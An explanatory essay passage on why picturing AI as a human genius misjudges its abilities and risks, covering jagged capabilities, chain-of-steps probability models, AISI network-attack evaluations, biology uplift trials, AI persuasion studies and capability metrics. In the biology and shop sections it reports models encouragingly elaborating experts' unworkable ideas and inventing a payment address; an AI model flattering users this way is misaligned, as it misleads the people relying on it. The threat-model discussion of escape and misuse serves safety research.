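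*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* shares Kelly's doubts about a single scale but draws a less comforting conclusion. If AI is a strange intelligence, people should expect even the most capable systems to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and such failures alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Someone who expects such a system to resemble a human genius will keep taking these failures as proof that it hasn't arrived.

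### A country of geniuses

The best-known use of the comparison on the other side is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He describes a future AI system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do from a computer, and works on its own for days or weeks. He expects that the computers used to train such a system could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

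Amodei first used the idea to estimate benefits. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as a way to edit genes. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune systems of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

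Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is about the dangers of AI. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner or statesman, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens and whether a dictator controlled it. Even if it was peaceful, it might put much of the world out of work. Fortune (2026) led its report with his suggestion that such a country could be the most serious national security threat in a century.

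A country of geniuses is a better comparison than a single genius because it accounts for how many AI systems there could be and how fast they could work. Amodei acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since the "geniuses" could have motives that no human has, and he discusses odd ways in which training could go wrong. But his definition assumes uniformly high competence. Each citizen is better than the best people at nearly everything, which excludes a system that can prove theorems but can't run an errand. The definition is a reasonable description of a possible future, but a poor one of the systems people will have to deal with before then, which may be dangerous in some respects long before they meet it.

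### What people assume about a genius

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks vastly better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees. Someone who imagines a super-Einstein is thinking only of quality and assumes the machine is like an ordinary human in every other respect.

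| What people expect of a genius | How an AI system can differ |
|---|---|
| One mind in one place | A company can run many copies of one model at the same time |
| Human speed | A model can read a page in a couple of seconds |
| Competence at ordinary tasks | A model may fail tasks that most people find easy |
| Decades of learning | Every copy starts with all that training gave the original |
| Human ambition | The user supplies the goal, or training produces one that no person would have |

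Cegłowski's argument from childhood depends on the fourth expectation. He says the cleverest animals take longest to grow up, so people would have to look after a young AI for decades before it could do any harm. Einstein was 26 when he published his great papers of 1905, and nobody could copy his training into a second physicist, but developers can train a model once and then copy it as often as their computers allow. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are an extreme case, because a computer can play millions of games of Go without waiting for anything outside it. A system that had to learn from patients or factories would take longer, but its copies would not have to repeat the training.

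Picturing a superintelligence as a human genius leads some people to expect too little ambition from it and others too much. Cegłowski lived with the cleverest person he ever met, who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. He concludes that a brilliant AI might not want to do much either. Others imagine a brilliant and ruthless politician. Both views assume that an AI's motives come from its temperament, but developers train models to complete the tasks people give them. A system with no wish for power could still do great damage if its user wanted it to, and a system could pursue a badly chosen goal more persistently than a lazy person would.

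### A million copies and one slow experiment

A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a research project needs three years of experiments that have to run one after another, two years of thinking in which each step depends on the last, and 25 years of thinking that researchers could divide among themselves. A lone genius would need 30 years. If $N$ copies work at $s$ times human speed, the time in years is

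$$T = 3 + \frac{2}{s} + \frac{25}{N s}$$

| Who does the thinking | Time for the project |
|---|---|
| One genius at human speed | 30 years |
| One genius at 10 times human speed | 5.7 years |
| A million copies at human speed | 5.0 years |
| A million copies at 10 times human speed | 3.2 years |
| A million copies at 100 times human speed | 3.02 years |

Copying doesn't shorten the two years of step-by-step thinking, because each step can begin only after the previous one is finished. Speed shortens all of the thinking but none of the experiments. In the last row, the copies do 100 million times as much thinking per day as the lone genius, but the project goes only about ten times as fast.

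Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Cells grow at their own speed, and physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn what happens inside one. Amodei lists similar limits, including missing data, laws and people's willingness to change their habits. AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet* adds that when people improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck.

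However, someone who considers only a single project will underestimate the copies. The million copies could split into 1,000 teams of 1,000, each with its own project. At 10 times human speed, each team would still finish in about 3.2 years if it had its own laboratory. The lone genius would complete about a tenth of one project in that time. The copies might also find a quicker experiment. If it took one year instead of three, each project would take 1.2 years.

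Many projects need no laboratory. If this one involved only software and its tests took almost no time, the lone genius would need 27 years, while the million copies running at 10 times human speed would need about ten weeks. How much a country of geniuses could do therefore depends heavily on how much of the work has to wait for physical processes. That share varies as much among dangerous projects as among useful ones.

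The two sides disagree about the size of that share. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, with no faster experiments in physics or biology, progress in AI might speed up by a factor of 50. If $w$ is the share of the work that does not speed up, then

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/1000} = 50$$

which gives a $w$ of about 2%. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which implies that $w$ is large. Even if half the work could not speed up, progress would only double. Yudkowsky adds that faster researchers would choose smaller experiments to avoid waiting, so nobody can simply measure $w$ in today's laboratories and apply it to theirs.

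The calculation is too generous to the copies in one way, because it treats them as a million different thinkers. Human groups already combine badly. Yudkowsky mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. Copies could exchange information much faster than people can talk, but they would share the same blind spots. If the errors of $N$ advisers correlate at $\rho$, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

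$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. If one copy believes that you can wash your car without taking it to the car wash, asking the other 999,999 won't help much.

### How far expertise can go

In *How feasible is the rapid development of artificial superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala asked how much room there is to improve on human experts. He started from research on how people become experts and concentrated on two skills, pattern recognition and mental simulation. A chess master uses pattern recognition to see a strong move at once. In mental simulation, someone imagines step by step what an action would lead to.

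People need years to collect enough experience, and they can keep only a few things in mind. The psychologist Gary Klein found that when experts simulate a situation, they rarely use more than three moving parts and about six steps. A machine could learn from far more cases than anyone meets in a lifetime and simulate much longer chains of events. Looking at these limits is a better basis for a forecast than Einstein's biography, because it shows which human limits a machine might escape.

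Other limits on prediction come from the world itself. If a small error in a weather forecast doubled every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because $2^{10} \approx 1{,}000$. Measurements a million times as precise would extend it by about twenty. People in politics and business also react to one another in ways that are hard to foresee, though the comparison with weather is inexact. Experts mostly become good at prediction where events follow regular patterns and the experts quickly find out whether they were right, and a machine needs feedback too.

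Sotala concluded that prediction has real limits but that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. His approach suggests that the improvement will be uneven, which makes a human genius a poor guide to what such an AI could do. A machine should outperform people most where human memory and patience are the main obstacles, as in checking a million lines of code. It should gain much less where nobody has the necessary data, as in predicting a coup ten years from now.

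### Many services in place of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed picturing many specialized AI systems instead of a single superintelligent mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he called this "comprehensive AI services". One system would design chips, another would translate, another would test software, and others would develop new services when people wanted them. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could do, but none would need to be a person-like agent with long-term plans of its own.

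Drexler's main argument was that AI research consists of separate tasks, such as proposing a design, running it and measuring the result. Developers could speed up progress enormously by automating each task, without building one mind that improves itself. He did not deny that someone could build such a mind, but he thought that people would already have powerful services by then, including some for defence, and that a general agent would add less than people expected.

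Drexler's account faces strong objections. Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts by itself will often outcompete one that waits for human approval, because people are slow and the system can learn from acting. Customers who want a finished product may not want to coordinate 40 services. AI development also took a different route from the one Drexler described. Developers found that a single model trained on text about nearly everything could translate, write code and summarise contracts, so they did not have to build a separate system for each task.

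A collection of services can also be dangerous even if none of them schemes. If one service finds weaknesses in a power grid and another writes software to exploit them, a person can use both to attack the grid. Drexler recognised that people could misuse services, but a reader who mainly fears an evil genius might find his proposal more reassuring than it should be.

His picture still fits the evidence in one important respect, because superhuman ability has come separately in chess, Go and parts of mathematics, not in one mind that suddenly surpassed people at everything. Today's general models fall between the two. Companies sell the same model as a programmer, a tutor and a customer-service agent, and Amodei expects groups of copies within his "country" to receive extra training for particular tasks. Those groups would look a good deal like Drexler's services, though they would all derive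 from the same model.

### Which dangers look too large and which too small

Threat models, step-by-step accounts of how a system could cause harm, go wrong in predictable ways when they picture the system as a human genius. The imagined genius sits in a room, invents a new weapon by thought alone and then talks a guard into opening the door. The invention is the least convincing step. In 2017 Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman AI might solve protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its shape, and so be able to build any biology. AI later predicted most protein structures, and AlphaFold won its creators a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold was a narrow system trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over several decades, and it did not give anyone the ability to build arbitrary organisms.

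AlphaFold disproved both the view that only an all-round genius could solve protein structure prediction and the view that a machine without a laboratory could add little. It could learn from decades of experimental results that were already public. People building a threat model should therefore ask which data already exist and which experiments someone would still have to run, instead of how clever the inventor is.

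Cegłowski's cat argument has held up worst on persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A system that has to talk to people to achieve its goals may therefore be less helpless than Cegłowski supposed.

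Being more persuasive than a human does not make the system irresistible. Suppose, for illustration, that a canvasser persuades 5 people in 100 to donate. A system three times as effective would persuade 15, and the other 85 would still give nothing. People also approve of giving to charity. They would probably resist much harder if a chatbot asked them to hand over a password or break the law, so the guard might well refuse to open the door.

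AI also seems to persuade by supplying facts, rather than by reading each listener deeply as a charismatic genius would. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), found that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model that can answer every objection with a relevant claim, true or false, has an advantage over a debater who has to rely on memory.

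The larger danger is that one model can talk to millions of people at once. A canvasser who holds 50 conversations a day and persuades 5% of people wins over two or three of them. A system that was no more persuasive but held a million conversations would win over 50,000. Someone trying to swing a close election would need only a great many fairly good speakers, not an irresistible one. People who picture a genius tend to miss this because they ask whether it could persuade them personally.

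Copying also multiplies ordinary mistakes. Suppose a human adviser and a chatbot each give dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. An adviser who talks to 20 people a day, 250 days a year, will do so about once in 20 years. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day will do so about 1,000 times a day. Nobody would call either an evil genius, and the chatbot is extremely safe by the standard people apply to professionals. However, the developer can apply a single correction to every copy.

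The most harmful habit may be waiting for an AI that resembles a human genius before worrying about the dangers. Kelly thinks superhuman AI is so unlikely that it should not guide policy, and expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, many of them better than people in particular ways. Even if he is right, some of those minds could excel at something dangerous. The persuasion results came from systems that need not be considered all-round geniuses. If a system can do one harmful thing extremely well, the person using it can do the rest, including simple tasks the system may fail at.

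## How the human pattern makes AI dangers look smaller or larger

A simple model shows how much a human helper can add to an uneven AI system. Treat a harmful act as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent and step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

A chain of five steps might look like this:

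| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| 95% at all five | 77% |
| 95% at four and 5% at one | 4% |
| 95% at four, while a person or tool reliably does the fifth | 81% |

An AI's weakness protects people from a threat only if the threat requires a skill the AI lacks and nothing else can supply that skill. For example, giving bad advice about car washes doesn't make an AI less able to attack a computer network, because the attack doesn't depend on that kind of advice.

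A chain of steps also magnifies errors in judging each step. Someone who judges a system by the human pattern and sees it fail an easy task will lower their estimate for every step. If they put each of five steps at 60% when the true figure is 95%, they will expect the chain to succeed 8% of the time instead of 77%. One brilliant result can mislead people in the other direction. If a system succeeds at one step 95% of the time and at each of the other four only 50% of the time, it will complete the chain 6% of the time, but an observer who assumes 95% for every step will expect 77%.

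The model leaves out repeated attempts. A step that works 5% of the time will work at least once in 60 tries about 95% of the time. A program may be able to make 60 tries in an afternoon if nobody notices the failures, whereas one laboratory experiment can take days. A low success rate is therefore better protection in a laboratory than on an unguarded network.

### Easy mistakes and a network attack

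Toner describes an AI system that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes made up its own payment address, so it couldn't receive the money. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It once told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and red tie. A person who did these things would not seem capable of planning a burglary, let alone a long attack on a company's computers.

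The sceptics who dismissed AI after the car-wash answers reasoned in a similar way. Tests of hacking ability show that AI is not harmless, but answers like these make it tempting to conclude that it is. Nobody has counted how many people draw that conclusion.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginner-level hacking tasks.

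AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the difference from the earlier version could be due to chance. A second simulation provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one could not complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

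In a chain of 32 steps, small differences in reliability matter a great deal. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, the two success rates of Mythos Preview would imply these chances of success at each step:

$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30 \qquad 0.984^{32} \approx 0.60$$

Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points would double the number of completed attacks. This may be why UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* found that Mythos Preview was not dramatically better than its rivals on isolated tasks but stood out on the long sequence. Someone who compared only single-task scores would have thought the models nearly equal.

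In these tests, AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulated company had no staff or software defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attacker would also have to get in and avoid detection. If the chance of each were 50%, a 60% success rate would fall to 15%. Those 50% figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for a well-defended company. The tests still show that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks, which is far more than its mistakes on easy tasks would suggest.

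Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest single tasks in AISI's tests, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. An observer who expected an AI to show common sense before it could do such tasks would have missed this ability.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The opposite error is easier to make in biology, where models do very well on written tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well people and models work out what went wrong in an experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. About three dozen experts averaged 22% and the latest models scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

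The experts' low marks are partly due to the format. A candidate has to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only 21% of the time, while someone with 92% accuracy on each statement will do so 56% of the time. A moderate advantage on each statement could produce the whole gap. Experts also averaged only 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so pictures don't explain the low marks.

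A virologist who outscored 94% of other experts could almost certainly guide a beginner through an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could too, in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

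| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do, and they expected models to more than double the success rate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

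The trial does not show that models are useless to beginners, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Completion was also higher among people with models at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

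In a study of written work, Zhang and colleagues gave beginners difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval does not quite overlap the one from the laboratory study. The studies measured different things and the written one had only 57 participants, but together they suggest that models helped much more with written questions than with laboratory work.

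Even on a written test, much of the models' knowledge did not reach the user. Beginners with models averaged 28% on the virology test, slightly above the experts but far below what the latest models scored alone. A beginner has to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer, and testing a model by itself measures neither skill. Hindustan Times quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, as saying that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

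### The step that failed

Clumsy hands explain the poor laboratory results less well than common sense and forecasts based on Moravec's paradox would suggest. Those forecasts predict that physical work will be the last that AI masters. In the trial, the researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a teacher at the bench, yet 55.3% of the internet-only group managed it, as did 68.8% of those with models.

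In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which re-examined one of the harder tasks using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 77 people who had models, only 29 had started the hands-on part with a plan that could work. The original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded, which made the problem look like a lack of hands-on skill.

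$$\frac{12}{56} \approx 21\% \qquad \frac{12}{29} \approx 41\%$$

Wrong advice from the models had therefore held many people back before their manual skill mattered. The 41% may overstate how well everyone would have done with good advice, because those who found a workable plan were perhaps also more capable. Still, part of the difficulty lay in a step that should have been easy for a system with expert marks in virology, since a human virologist with such marks would seldom get it wrong.

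Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 participants who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% had succeeded, successes on this task would have risen from 12 to about 25. This is a guess about one task, but it shows why results from mid-2025 are a poor guide to what newer models could do.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work. They consider inexperience a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Their argument should make governments cautious, but it doesn't establish how often a beginner would succeed.

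OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. Their concern is compatible with the trial, which found no significant help but could not rule out substantial help, because its interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

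In later tests by Anthropic, Mythos helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. Yet every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an idea that could not work, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness with everyday requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. This seemingly trivial fault does matter for the threat, because somebody has to notice when a step in a complex experiment is impossible.

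An expert is more likely to notice. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told the newspaper that people with advanced degrees might gain more from AI than beginners do. In the chain model, the expert supplies practical skill and a sense of what is plausible, and the AI adds speed and breadth. Testing only beginners would miss this combination.

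Machines can also do some of the missing steps. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, people chose the scientific question and set the limits, GPT-5 designed the experiments, and robots carried out more than 36,000 of them. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cost of making a protein fell 40% below the previous record. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and data analysis tools, but they improved the ingredients at the same time, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed. The project shows that a model without hands can still do laboratory research, but not that an attacker could use one this way, since the robots belonged to a company whose staff knew what they were making.

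Such projects are still unusual. Scientists use AI a lot, but it has helped them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### Whether an even system is safer

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), gives reasons why an uneven system could be more dangerous than an even one and reasons why it could be less dangerous. One reason it could be less dangerous is that a specialist with large gaps in its abilities may be unable to carry out a complicated plan alone. It would depend on people to fill those gaps, and they could refuse or intervene, whereas an even system would not need their help.

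The chain model supports this, but only as long as the system acts alone. Compare two systems that have the same average reliability over five steps:

| | Even system (80% at every step) | Uneven system (95% at four steps, 20% at one) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 33% | 16% |
| With a person who reliably does one step | 41% | 81% |

Whether uneven abilities make an AI safer depends on the threat. For a given average reliability, an AI working alone is most likely to complete a chain of steps when it is equally reliable at each one. Even abilities are therefore more worrying if the threat is an AI escaping human control, but uneven abilities are more worrying if the threat is criminals using AI, because a criminal can do the step the AI is bad at.

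Morris and colleagues also describe the "Golem Problem", named after the clay creature of Jewish legend that follows orders without understanding them. A system could be superhuman at programming but lack the common sense to foresee what its program will do. It might pursue a narrow goal and cause an accident.

Unevenness alone adds little to this risk if the system is reliable on average. Suppose a job has five steps and any mistake causes an accident. A system that is 99% reliable at every step will cause an accident in 4.9% of jobs. A system that is 99.9% reliable at four steps and 95.4% reliable at the fifth has the same average and will cause an accident in 5.0% of jobs.

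The picture changes when people check the work. A supervisor who judges the system as they would a person will check the four hard steps and skip the easy one. If the supervisor catches every mistake on the steps they check, and the easy step is the uneven system's weak one, these accidents remain:

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Supervisor checks everything except the easy step | 1.0% | 4.6% |
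| Supervisor checks only the easy step | 3.9% | 0.4% |

An uneven system is much more dangerous than an even one if its supervisor checks the wrong things, but much safer if its supervisor knows where it is weak. Accidents are "blind" largely because people expect the system to struggle where they would, so they watch the steps that people find hard. The shop that sold cubes at a loss is a harmless example, since few managers would think to check whether a shopkeeper knows what the stock cost.

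Morris and colleagues add that companies should monitor a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. Safety tests now look mainly for unusually strong abilities, such as hacking, but a complex attack requires several abilities together, so improvement in the weakest ones may be an early warning. In the opening example, raising the weak step's success rate from 5% to 50% makes the whole chain ten times as likely to succeed, while perfecting one of the strong steps makes it only about 5% more likely.

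An AI's weakest ability overall may be irrelevant to a particular threat. Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack at a time when even the best model in Wu and colleagues' test still fell for almost half of the impossible requests. The warning sign for each threat is the weakest skill that the threat requires and that neither a person nor a tool can supply.

### Bottlenecks that give way

A weak step can also make progress look slower than it is. In *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), Ethan Mollick describes how a single weakness, or bottleneck, can hold back a system that is otherwise ready, so people conclude AI will never do the job. Developers then concentrate on the weakness, and when they fix it, the whole system improves sharply. The historian Thomas Hughes had seen this in the growth of electrical networks and called such a weakness a "reverse salient".

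Mollick's main example is harmless. For more than a year, models could summarise a book well but made dull slides, because they had to build each slide by writing code. Then Google released a much better image generator, which let its software draw whole slides in almost any style, although the models' ability to summarise had not suddenly improved.

The chain model produces the same kind of jump. A task with four steps at 95% and one at 5% has a 4% chance of success. If developers raise the four strong steps to 99%, the chance rises only to 4.8%, and an observer will see hardly any progress. If they then raise the weak step to 95%, the chance of success jumps to 91%. But a jump this large happens only when the last serious weakness is fixed. If two of the five steps start at 5% and the rest at 95%, raising one weak step to 95% increases the chance from 0.2% to 4%, and the system still almost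 always fails.

AISI's second simulation is a small example of how getting stuck at one step can hide what a model could do at later ones. The simulation centres on industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the part that would have tested that ability. A month later, a newer version completed the whole simulation.

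Other bottlenecks don't depend on the model's ability. A team using GPT-4.1 redid 12 large medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take one person about 12 years, and was more accurate than human reviewers. The model still could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases. Email access is easy to add, but clinical trials will still need real patients and months of waiting however much models improve. Threats also have both kinds of bottleneck, and safety planners can rely more on steps that need scarce materials or long waits than on a mistake that the next model may not make.

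Mollick expects little warning before AI overcomes a bottleneck. As with self-driving cars, testing each skill separately can show that only one weakness remains, but not when it will be overcome.

### What would decide between the arguments

The laboratory question is the easiest to settle. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, planned a follow-up with newer models for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If the newer models give correct advice and beginners still fail in the lab, the barrier is hands-on skill, and the virology scores made the danger look too large. If far more of them succeed, the barrier was bad advice, and the newer models have already removed it.

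The follow-up would have to be much bigger to produce a clear result. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, and the first trial had 77 in one group and 76 in the other. Recording each step separately would help more than adding people, as the notebooks showed, because many more participants reach an early step than finish. Including people with some training would also be useful, because they may be the first to gain a dangerous amount of help from AI.

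Written tests could also be made more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests based on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. If scores on such tasks were better than the virology test at predicting who succeeds in the lab, safety testers would have a cheaper substitute for an eight-week trial.

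There is not yet evidence of how well models attack networks that have active defenders. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations. If success rates then collapse, the April and May results will be a poor guide to how models would do against well-run companies. If the rates fall only slightly, people who dismissed these models because of their silly mistakes will have been badly wrong.

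The dispute about even and uneven systems needs a different comparison. Morris and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data and call for research on how unevenness relates to real harm. Researchers could take models with similar average scores but different spreads and give each the same long tasks, once alone and once with a person allowed to do one step. The chain model predicts that the even models will do better alone and the uneven ones better with help. If the uneven models did as well alone, perhaps by working around their weak steps, their gaps would offer less protection than the argument implies. Researchers could test the other half of the argument by using accident records to see whether the mistake came at a step that people had thought too easy to check.

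Mollick's claim would gain support if success rates on whole tasks stayed near zero for several releases and then jumped after one skill improved. Steady gains would count against it. Researchers need to measure each step before the jump, because afterwards they can no longer tell which weakness was holding the system back.

All of these tests risk going out of date. Active Site took six months to publish its trial, and in that time four leading models with better biological abilities came out. A trial of the complete chain will nearly always cover models that people have stopped using, but a test of one step can be finished before the next release.

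## Measuring an AI system's abilities separately

Testing an AI system's abilities one by one requires deciding which abilities to list and what to measure them against. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to do this since 2025. All of them produce a capability profile, though two then reduce it to a single number.

### A single number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues start with a system's scores on several tasks and human scores on the same tasks. If the system scores $x_i$ on task $i$, where people average $\mu_i$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, its score in human units is

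$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Some results would swamp the rest, such as a computer's speed at arithmetic, so the researchers cut every score back to a limit, for example 3 above or below the human average. Their jaggedness index, $J$, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores $z'_i$ across $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A system that beats people by the same margin at everything has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that is equally bad at everything.

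The researchers work through an example with two tests, the AIME (an American mathematics contest) and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, or $z$ = 1.99 | 41%, or $z$ = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, or $z$ = 2.29 | 75%, or $z$ = 0.47 | 0.91 |

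With two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between the scores. $J$ fell because Gemini improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model.

A $J$ of 1.50 is hard to judge because the index compares a model with the average of many people, which is smooth by definition, while individual people are uneven too. If scores on the two tests were normally distributed and correlated at 0.5 among people, the average person would have a $J$ of about 0.4. Fewer than one person in 300 would reach 1.50, but about 7% would reach 0.91, so the newer model would be no more uneven on these two tests than a fair number of people.

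The index also depends heavily on who the people are. The mathematics scores come from contestants, who are far better at mathematics than most adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their $J$ would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. The tests' ceilings cause another problem. A system with full marks on both tests would score 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, which gives

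$$J = \frac{2.50 - 1.57}{2} \approx 0.47$$

By this measure, a system that never made a mistake would be slightly more uneven than the average person.

### A score out of 100 for general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence and made each worth 10% of the total score. They divided each broad ability into narrower ones and gave sample tasks, so that anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks.

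| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
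| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for storing memories is the most useful number in the table. To earn these points, a system must learn something new, such as a story, a procedure or a user's preference, and remember it later. Nearly every employee can do this, so employers don't think to ask about it in interviews.

The total score is less useful than the separate scores. A system with full marks for everything else but no ability to store memories would score 90%, and so would appear to have nearly matched an educated adult. Adding up scores works better for people, because someone who is strong in one ability is usually strong in the others.

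The scoring also hides exceptional strengths. GPT-5 gets 10% for mathematics because it can do what a well-educated adult can do, and a system that was better than every living mathematician would get the same 10%. This suits Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of defining human-level AI, but it makes the score a poor warning of danger, since a system could become superhuman at breaking into computer networks without its score rising.

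### Comparing a system with a sample of people

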